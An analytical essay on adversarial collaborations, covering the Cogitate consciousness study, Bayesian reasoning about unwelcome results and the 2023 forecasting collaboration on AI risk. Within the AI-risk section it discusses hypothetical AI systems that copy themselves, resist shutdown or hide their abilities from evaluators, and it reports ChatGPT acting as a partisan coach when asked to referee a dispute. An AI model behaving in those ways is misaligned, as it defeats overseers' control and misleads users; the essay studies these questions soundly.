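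Planning for the collaboration began in 2018. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the method and predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023) before the consortium presented its results that June. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the full results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Supporters of both theories approved the design, and neutral teams did the research. However, the consortium's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Melanie Boly, a proponent of integrated information theory, as a leader of one of the sites that recorded brain activity.

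The study had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. They watched for particular targets, but half the pictures in each block belonged to categories irrelevant to the task. This helped the researchers separate the brain activity involved in seeing a picture from the activity involved in doing the task.

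| Subject of the prediction | Workspace theory | IIT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the picture | The front has to be involved | The back is enough, and the front adds nothing | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| How the brain maintains the experience | Bursts at the front when the picture appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture is visible | Sustained activity at the back, and a burst at the front only when the picture appeared |
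| How areas communicate | Brief synchrony between the front and areas that recognise faces or objects | Sustained synchrony within the back | The measure chosen in advance supported neither |

The missing burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the relevant frontal areas showed the predicted pattern. Ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the method could detect it. The main problem for IIT was the lack of sustained synchrony. IIT passed the second test, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain showed sustained activity, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. An additional analysis of communication, using a different measure, fitted workspace theory better than IIT.

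IIT's supporters said the results supported their overall view. They accepted that the third prediction had failed, but suggested that they might have chosen the wrong frequency range, or that there were too few electrodes to detect the synchrony. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The supporters also objected that the final analysis used a looser rule for selecting electrodes than the registered one. The consortium had relaxed the rule because electrodes were scarce, and reported similar results when it used only electrodes that responded to the pictures.

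The workspace side also found support in the results. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* emphasises the burst of activity when a picture appeared. It also argues that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every picture was clearly visible. This is a real limitation, but Dehaene had approved the design, and the limitation does not explain why there was no burst when the picture disappeared.

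Kahneman, who advised the project, had predicted that the theorists would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. He was only partly right, because although both sides kept their theories, IIT's supporters admitted a failed prediction and said the electrodes might explain it. Researchers can check this explanation with denser recordings in animals. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Tononi co-authored, describes a new test in monkeys and mice.

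Other critics doubted that the experiment tested the theories. The New York Times (2025) reported that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. The psychologist Joel Snyder said that other theories could have produced the same predictions. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls the predictions "quite peripheral", because deriving them from the theories takes many extra assumptions about the brain. Duhem described this problem, and agreeing on a test in advance does not remove it. Ferrante and colleagues accept that theorists could revise their claims about the brain while keeping the mathematical core of their theories.

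One of the theorists, the IIT supporter Christof Koch, did concede a related question. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers that science would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and in 2023 he admitted he had lost and handed over a bottle of Madeira, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025). The bet had a deadline and a winner, while the Cogitate study had criteria for passing and failing each prediction but no formula for how far a failure should lower confidence in a theory. Intrepid, another collaboration on consciousness, is trying to supply one. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a Bayesian method, set out before the results, for comparing how well each theory predicted them.

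### What participants reported

These four cases might be unusual, so a larger sample helps. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29 people from 13 of those projects. They asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs by the end. Ten people (about 34%) reported a shift, 7 (24%) reported none, and 12 (41%) gave a more complicated answer.

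The 34% reported that either side had changed its mind, so the figure does not measure how many people changed their own. Those who reported a change thought both sides had moved about equally or their opponent had moved towards them. Five people complained that their opponent had not moved enough, and nobody thought the results favoured their opponent.

Scholars rarely abandoned a theory, but they often refined it. One explained that the studies showed when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought no result had justified doing so, because both sides usually turned out to have exaggerated. By Bayes' rule, a result that is about equally likely under both theories shouldn't change anyone's views much. Many participants became more sceptical of behavioural science in general after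 seeing how easily a researcher can design an experiment to support an argument.

Everyone who replied came from a project that was complete or nearly complete. Isch and colleagues found one failed project, but nobody from it answered. People who expect to lose may refuse to take part, and those who did lose may be less willing to discuss it. Even among the 87 people contacted, the share who would report a shift could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 58 who didn't reply would, to 78%, if all of them would. The survey also relied on memory, so asking people for their probabilities before and after the experiment would give a better answer.

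The participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, but most thought the quality was higher. 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations.

### Whether onlookers change their minds

Kahneman expected few participants to change their minds. In the lecture he described experiments he had run about 40 years earlier with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, to settle a disagreement about attention. He would design an experiment, and Treisman would agree that the result he predicted would contradict her theory. When the prediction proved correct, she would find a convincing way to reconcile the result with her view within minutes. He did the same when she designed tests of his theory. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become cleverer when they have to explain an unwelcome result.

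An explanation that someone finds afterwards can still be correct. How much it should count depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose a result has an 80% chance if the rival theory is true and normally only a 5% chance if the proponent's theory is true. The proponent then thinks of a complication that would raise the 5% to 80%. If the complication had a 10% chance of being true before the experiment, the chance of the result under the proponent's theory was

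10% × 80% + 90% × 5% = 12.5%

The likelihood ratio in favour of the rival theory is then 6.4. It would have been 16 without the complication.

| Chance of the complication, judged beforehand | Chance of the result under the proponent's theory | Proponent's belief in the theory (80% before) | Onlooker's belief in the theory (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 38% | 14% |
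| 50% | 42.5% | 68% | 35% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The proponent's confidence will not fall if they treat the complication as if it had been certain from the start. An onlooker with nothing to defend may give the complication a prior probability of 10% and end up with 14% confidence in the theory. Adversarial collaboration could therefore advance science even if the participants never change their views. Kahneman argued that everyone can eventually see when a theory is surviving only on excuses, "except perhaps the theorist". The neuroscientist Anil Seth likewise told The New York Times that the best hope for a successful adversarial collaboration is that "other people may change their minds".

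Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning. Kahneman's main example was behavioural priming, the claim that subtle cues change what people do, for example that thinking about old age makes them walk more slowly. He said that researchers who had published such results never conceded, but that graduate students learned not to stake their careers on them. This effect on onlookers was real, but it came from failed replications rather than adversarial collaborations.

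Kahneman's reaction to the failed replications of priming studies also complicates the argument, because he was an onlooker who kept the beliefs he had thought the studies supported. He had relied on the studies in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and he accepted that the evidence was gone and publicly retracted the chapter. Yet he could not think of a single important opinion he had changed as a result.

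The consciousness study provides little evidence that onlookers changed their views. Three months after the consortium presented its results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience and criticised the experiment for not testing the theory's fundamental claims. Many of the signatories probably disliked IIT already, so the letter does not show that the results lowered their opinion of it. Lau, who helped write the letter, said in 2025 that the results did not seem to have affected the theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson is about brain measurements, since several theories share the predictions that failed.

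Researchers could test the onlooker argument by asking uninvolved specialists, before and after publication, how likely they think each theory is. A second group could read only each side's final interpretation, to show whether the shared data make a difference. Isch and colleagues surveyed only participants, so their results don't test the argument.

### Using AI as a referee or designer

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist, doubts that adversarial collaborations overcome bias, because they often end with both sides agreeing only that more research is needed. *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (Schimmack, 2026) proposes using AI to declare a winner. As a demonstration, Schimmack asked ChatGPT to judge his dispute with the statistician Erik van Zwet over a method for detecting publication bias that Schimmack had helped develop. ChatGPT wrote a mock football report in which Schimmack won 5–4.

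Schimmack thinks AI makes a good referee because it does not care who wins. But ChatGPT acted more like his coach than a referee. In its report, it addressed him as "you", advised him not to reply again, and suggested that he bring any new simulations from his opponent "here first". In a fairer trial, both sides would agree on the model and the instructions, and someone would check that the verdict stayed the same when the names were swapped.

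A language model might be more useful while the opponents are designing the experiment. It could compare the two laboratories' full procedures and look for differences like the one in Latham's and Erez's instructions. It could also list explanations each side might give for an unwelcome result, so both could judge their plausibility before seeing the data. The list would probably be incomplete, since Reber and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting the points on which their own forecasts would differ. But even a partial list would make it harder to pretend later that an unlikely explanation had always been obvious.

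### The experiment that AI disputes lack

In all four disputes, the opponents could run an experiment, and most could run another when the first left doubts. For example, Hertwig and Kahneman could remove the unrelated questions and ask people again, and supporters of IIT can look for the missing synchrony in monkeys.

Ana and Ben can agree on a test and write down their predictions, but they cannot run the test yet, so neither has to face a wrong prediction. In Kahneman's collaborations, both sides discovered weaknesses in their theories when results contradicted their predictions.

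They could run an adversarial collaboration on a proxy, such as the experiment that gives researchers different computing budgets. This would stop either of them from choosing a design that favours their own view, but the loser could still object that today's researchers are a poor guide to future AI systems. That objection would be harder to dismiss than those of the consciousness theorists, whose experiments at least studied human brains. Researchers who organised an adversarial collaboration on the risk from AI itself therefore had to rely on discussion and forecasts instead of an experiment.

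## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues ran this collaboration in April and May 2023 and released the results in 2024. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters had disagreed widely about the risk of extinction and had barely persuaded one another. For the 2023 collaboration, the organisers recruited fewer people, gave them more help, and asked them to work out why they disagreed.

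### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended or approved people for this "concerned" group.

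The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. They also argued on a private forum. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

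Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. All but one of the questions would resolve by about 2030.

### How far opinions moved

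| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The sceptics did not move in any clear direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and their median rose while their mean fell. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, credited the political and public response to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Only two gave reasons more closely related to the arguments, such as giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. The study had no comparison group that made forecasts in both months without the discussions, so nobody can tell how much of the fall would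 have happened anyway.

One sceptic, who started at 0.000001%, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later, so this one was already too low. The sceptic noticed the mistake and multiplied the forecast by ten.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the disagreement lasted. The two sides might not have engaged with each other properly, might expect different things by 2030, might expect different things after 2030, or might reason differently about the world in general.

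### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. Each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own. The concerned group knew that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be hard to kill everyone. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought AI was progressing quickly and that nobody knew how to control it.

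This makes it unlikely that the superforecasters hadn't heard the case for worrying. However, the organisers judged the match themselves, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of their opponents left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Only one concerned participant had named this argument in the survey, but it turned out to be close to the centre of the dispute.

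The study also tested the sceptics' engagement better than the concerned group's. The concerned group spent less than half as much time and had no similar programme of reading and expert sessions. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems right.

### The best shared crux

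If the disagreement came from different expectations about the next few years, learning what happened by 2030 should remove much of it. The best question for testing this was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment.

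| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds this | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does not | 0.10% | 22.8% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a column does not describe any one person. An appendix to the study differently reports the typical change after a "yes" answer, as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25% for sceptics and from 22.9% to 30.5% for the concerned.

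The claim that this crux would close about 5% of the gap comes from one pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gives the finding a 15% chance, and Yael gives it 31.5%.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If an evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If no evaluator does | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

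The VOD formula uses a compromise probability for the finding, here 22.2%, and gives a 5.35% reduction in disagreement. In percentage points, the expected gap is

22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 = 21.7

which is one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, apparently because they took 5.35% off the original gap instead of averaging the two new ones.

A yes would push this pair further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. All the expected narrowing comes from the case in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried. The size of the expected narrowing depends on whose probabilities are right. Yael's possible future forecasts must average to 22.9%, so Yael expects the gap to stay almost the same. Blake thinks a no is more likely and expects the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points.

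So little of the gap closes mainly because the two sides disagree about what the finding would mean. After a yes, the median sceptic would still put the risk at only 1%, whereas a yes would bring the two sides together if they agreed that such an AI would be very dangerous. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and gives the finding a 1% chance could not go above 10% after a yes without contradicting those estimates.

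People on the same side also interpreted the finding differently. Gus, a sceptic, would go from 0.5% to 5%, because it would suggest that people were building systems that were hard to control. James, another sceptic, pointed out that the abilities might be weak and that discovering them would probably lead to better safeguards. Ume, from the concerned group, would fall from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a hostile system clever enough to pass would probably hide its abilities, so one that openly demonstrated them was probably safe.

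Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 possible pairs. Counting its quick and longer versions together, this question was the best shared crux for 49 pairs, while the next best question came top for seven. Resolving it would remove 23% of the disagreement for one pair but increase the disagreement for a few others.

### Different cruxes for each side

The table shows the evaluation question alongside other questions from the study. Informativeness is again a percentage of the maximum, and the last column gives the median pair's VOD as a share of their disagreement. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

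| By 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Informativeness: concerned | Informativeness: sceptics | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% | −10.3% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | −2.0% |
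| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.4% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |
| Developers disable an expensive AI that seeks power | 30% | 5% | 0.38% | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% | −1.0% |
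| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% | −1.6% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. The researchers will probably not halve their estimates. If they don't, the concerned group would become slightly more worried and the sceptics would stay the same, so the expected gap between the groups grows.

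Participants probably meant that they would take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, not that they would copy their peers. This makes the question informative but not very useful, since a government can't learn from it what evidence to look for.

Otherwise, the concerned group mostly wanted to know whether alignment was going well. The sceptics wanted to know whether anything could kill everyone and whether AI systems would seek power.

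People can also disagree strongly about an event that is not a crux for either side. The median forecasts differed most on mandatory testing, at 80% and 10%, but the answer would not affect the median person in either group. Nor would the answer on economic growth. Several participants noted that the US had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe. Four other questions also scored zero for both groups, including one about AI writing published review articles and popular apps. Some of these zeros may be due to poor wording, since both sides cared about whether AI systems with almost any goal would seek resources and resist shutdown, but two of the questions on this scored zero.

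### How far to trust the crux scores

A question with a low score for a group can still be a crux for some of its members. For the median person, the highest-scoring question achieved 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Most people could therefore name a question that would matter to them, but they named different ones. These figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than 30 rough scores is likely to be inflated by error.

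With 11 people in each group, many of the rankings could also be due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups at random from the same participants to see whether the order changed. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above any other given question about 75% of the time, and much of the order further down was noise.

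More time could also reverse an answer. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second more deadly or expensive than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. The median after about an hour on a slightly clarified version was 17%, lower than the group's original forecast. Individual answers to that version ranged from 6% to 90%.

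The organisers worked out the risk given a no from the other three probabilities instead of asking for it, so any error in those three carries over. Yael's 19.4% depends on the 30.5% Yael gave for a yes. Had Yael said 25%, the inferred figure would have been 21.9%. That 2.5-point difference is larger than the one point by which the best crux was supposed to narrow the gap. Asking for the fourth number directly would have shown whether Yael really expected to become less worried.

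Participants may also be wrong about how they would react. Concerned participants often predicted that new policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates within two months because of attention to policy. Yael's estimate fell from 22.9% to 17.5% during the study, after Yael learned more about how often humans had driven related species extinct. Yael had predicted a smaller drop for 2030 if evaluators found nothing.

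Finally, participants considered each crux separately, though by 2030 they will know all the answers. Apart from the evaluation question, the best shared cruxes were a demanding robotics test (2.8%), a war between major powers (2.1%) and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI (2.0%). If these three and the evaluation question each closed their share of whatever gap remained, together they would close about 12%. Several alarming events together could have a much larger effect, because a sceptic might dismiss one laboratory test but not a test followed by a shutdown and a disaster. But related events could also add little to one another, and the study cannot show which is more likely.

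No single near-term question in the study would remove much of the typical disagreement, but this does not show that short-term expectations are unimportant.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides agreed surprisingly well about some distant events. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

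The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and AI might need physical abilities that take much longer to develop. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

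At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

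The last row implies that the concerned group puts the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* highlighted this result, noting that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years.

The two groups may be worried about different catastrophes. For the period before 2100, the concerned group thought the most likely bad outcome was AI deliberately causing extinction, and gave it a 12% chance. The sceptics gave it 0.02%. They thought the most likely bad outcome was people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state, and gave that a 4% chance. The survey did not separate the outcomes after 2100, so the sceptics' 30% could be mostly misery or mostly extinction. Also,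 nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries.

Timing clearly explains part of the disagreement about 2100, and the difficulty of killing the last people explains less of it. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still 32% and 1%.

The one crux with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Yet agreeing on this forecast would not be enough, because participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four saw no effect. Vincent, from the concerned group, thought it would show that AI was powerful enough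 to be dangerous. Stella, from the same group, thought it would show that people had learned to control AI, partly because the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the dispute reflects wider differences in how people reason. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about complicated events usually fail. The concerned group tended to start from the fact that many other species died out after humans arrived, and expected humans to fare badly beside something more intelligent.

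Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that each side treated a different outcome as the default. Many sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Many concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has five independent items, all with a 50% chance. The first method gives a 3% risk of extinction and the second gives 97%. Both calculations are correct, so the argument must be about which list describes the situation and whether its items are independent.

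This explanation fits much of what participants wrote, but it has the least direct evidence. The organisers inferred it from the discussions and did not test it. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that a general difference in reasoning should show up on other subjects. If the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments only about AI, it may be making an exception for a conclusion it already holds. Another reader suggested that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory, whatever arguments they usually prefer. Asking both groups about an unrelated long-range dispute would help separate these possibilities, and Rosenberg and colleagues propose research of this kind.

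The organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly and could argue well, which makes it harder to generalise about either side. The results do not show how a typical AI researcher or forecaster would respond to the same eight weeks.

### Whether better cruxes exist

Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find stronger cruxes and invited readers to suggest some. They also argue that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This does not follow, since people can keep disagreeing a lot over a good crux for as long as nobody knows the answer. Alice and Bob, whom they invented as an example, disagree a lot even though learning whether artificial general intelligence arrives should remove about 40% of their disagreement.

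The study therefore does not rule out a much better crux. In follow-up interviews, two of the sceptics said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. Whether AI can do this might be a better question than economic growth, because it tests one of their reasons for expecting a long delay.

A more precise question is not necessarily a better crux. During the study, a moderator suggested one to Blake, asking whether an AI given a harmless task, such as booking a restaurant, would start copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown. Because the task is harmless, this removes the objection that evaluators had prompted the behaviour. Blake called the question "somewhat useful" but said a yes would not change the forecast much, because Blake already thought such behaviour was plausible and thought that a limited incident might make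 people more careful. Real physical harm would matter more to Blake, especially if it continued or got worse.

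## Saying in advance how evidence will change a belief

Blake told the moderator in advance how much it would matter if an AI resisted shutdown while booking a restaurant. This was a rough *update rule*, an advance statement of how each possible result will change a belief. A full rule gives a number for every result. The numbers are ordinary conditional forecasts, but the person publishes them all so that others can later check whether the person kept to them.

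### An update rule for an AI crux

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published most of an advance statement of this kind in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing about how AI would develop and looked for a near-term prediction on which they differed. They chose whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

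Christiano then wrote down how a gold would change two of his broader beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would rise from 25% to around 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI far surpasses human abilities in a short time, would rise from 30% to 50%. He didn't say what his probabilities would be without a gold, but they can be calculated from the other numbers, because his current probability of each event must equal the average of its two possible later values, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

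| Result by the end of 2025 | Probability | Transformative AI by 2040 | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 40% | 50% |
| AI does not win gold | 92% | 23.7% | 28.3% |
| Weighted average, which must equal the present belief | | 25% | 30% |

The rule also shows how strong he thought the evidence would be. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so he must have thought a gold was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not.

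Christiano said he would update less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and would make none of these updates for a silver or bronze, to which he gave roughly a 20% chance. If a silver or bronze left his estimate at 25%, then no medal, which had the remaining 72% chance, would have to lower it to 23.3%.

### When every result confirms the view

Ana can use the same check on her own reasoning. She is 70% confident that automated research would sharply speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose she says she will raise her confidence to 88% if researchers with small computing budgets invent nearly as much as those with large ones. If they don't, she says she will raise it to 75%, because that result would show that human researchers waste chips and that AI systems have a lot of room to do better.

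Each of these reactions might sound reasonable on the day, but together they are inconsistent with Ana's current confidence of 70%, because any average of 88% and 75% lies between the two. She gives the favourable result a 48% chance, which makes her average 81%. If she believes the story about waste, her confidence should already be 81%, and the unfavourable result would then lower it to 75%.

The check also connects the size of each change to how likely the result is. If Ana says she would rise to 88% after a favourable result but fall only to 69% after an unfavourable one, she must think the favourable one has about a 5% chance, so she can't also say she expects it about half the time. For a given rise, the more likely someone thinks a favourable result is, the further their belief must fall if it doesn't occur.

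A rule can pass the check and still be unreasonable. Ana's would pass if she said that she will stay at 70% whatever happens, but Ben would then know that the experiment is not a crux for her and could skip it. It is also not suspicious for someone to expect their view to be confirmed most of the time. Christiano saw a 92% chance of becoming slightly more confident that transformative AI would not arrive by 2040, balanced by an 8% chance of becoming much less confident.

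### Why anyone would need a rule

An ideal reasoner would not need to write down a rule for updating a belief, because Bayes' rule gives the same update for a given result whether it is calculated before or after the result is known. The case for fixing a rule in advance depends on how real people fall short of this ideal.

To decide how much a result should change a belief, someone has to estimate how probable the result was under each hypothesis. For most AI cruxes, nobody can look these probabilities up, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

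The next premise is that knowing a result distorts how people judge it. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reviews studies in which scientists rated research more highly when it agreed with their views. People also protect a belief by thinking of an extra explanation for a result that conflicts with it. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) studied this habit in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*.

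The argument then assumes that people judge evidence more fairly before they see it, which is plausible because they don't yet know which answer will suit them. If Ana exaggerates how strongly a good result would support her, she must also accept a bigger fall in confidence after a bad one to pass the averaging check. Finally, the argument assumes that a written rule has some influence on people, because they or their critics will notice if they abandon it. If all this is true, people who fix their rules in advance will have more accurate beliefs.

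There is good evidence against one part of the argument, because thinking about hypothetical results is hard. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) reports an online experiment with two bags of blue and orange balls. A computer chose a bag at random and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many balls of each colour were in each bag, and had to estimate the probability that the computer had chosen a particular bag. Some made their estimate after seeing the ball. Others had to give two estimates before seeing it, one in case it was blue and one in case it was orange.

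The estimates that people made in advance were a third further from the correct answer, mostly because they changed their beliefs too little. People who considered only one hypothetical colour made errors more than 50% larger than those of people who saw the ball. Considering both colours removed this disadvantage when the two were equally informative, but did not help when one was more informative. Most of the economists whom Aina and colleagues consulted had expected thinking ahead to help or do no harm.

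Nobody in the experiment cared which bag the computer had picked, so the experiment measured the downside of deciding in advance but could not measure the benefit. The participants had all the numbers they needed but combined them incorrectly. This suggests that someone writing an update rule can avoid the error by stating how probable each result is under each hypothesis and using Bayes' rule to calculate the new belief, instead of imagining how convinced they would feel.

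### What psychologists predicted and what they did

McDiarmid and colleagues tested how people react to real evidence in a 2021 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which McDiarmid's dissertation describes in detail. Large teams of psychologists were about to repeat a number of well-known experiments. Before the results came out, psychologists in McDiarmid's study read summaries of three of the original experiments and gave the probability that each effect was real, meaning larger than a trivial size (a tenth of a standard deviation).

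Participants randomly assigned to one group also read how the replication would work. They then said what they would believe after each of six possible results, in effect writing an update rule. Twelve to 18 months later, everyone saw the actual results and gave new probabilities. The analysis covered 1,096 people.

The researchers used each person's original estimates to calculate what Bayes' rule would recommend. They separated the cases where the person should have become less confident from those where they should have become more confident.

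| Average probability that the effect was real | Before | Predicted | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence should fall | 63.2% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 5.2% |
| Confidence should rise | 68.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 97.5% |

The psychologists changed their confidence in the right direction, by about 60% of the recommended amount when it should have fallen and 40% when it should have risen. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021) says that they were good at predicting their own reactions. This is fair for failed replications, where their prediction was less than three points off. But they expected successful replications to barely change their confidence, and it rose by 12 points.

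The Bayesian model probably overstates how much participants should have changed their beliefs, because it treats each replication as a perfect test of the original effect. A psychologist who thought there was a 40% chance that the new experiment differed in a way that made it irrelevant could reasonably remain about 28% confident. But such doubts explain only part of the gap between the participants and the model. Some participants gave a replication the highest rating for quality and said that it hardly differed from the original. When their confidence should have fallen, it ended at 16.7% on average, compared with 4.0% under the model.

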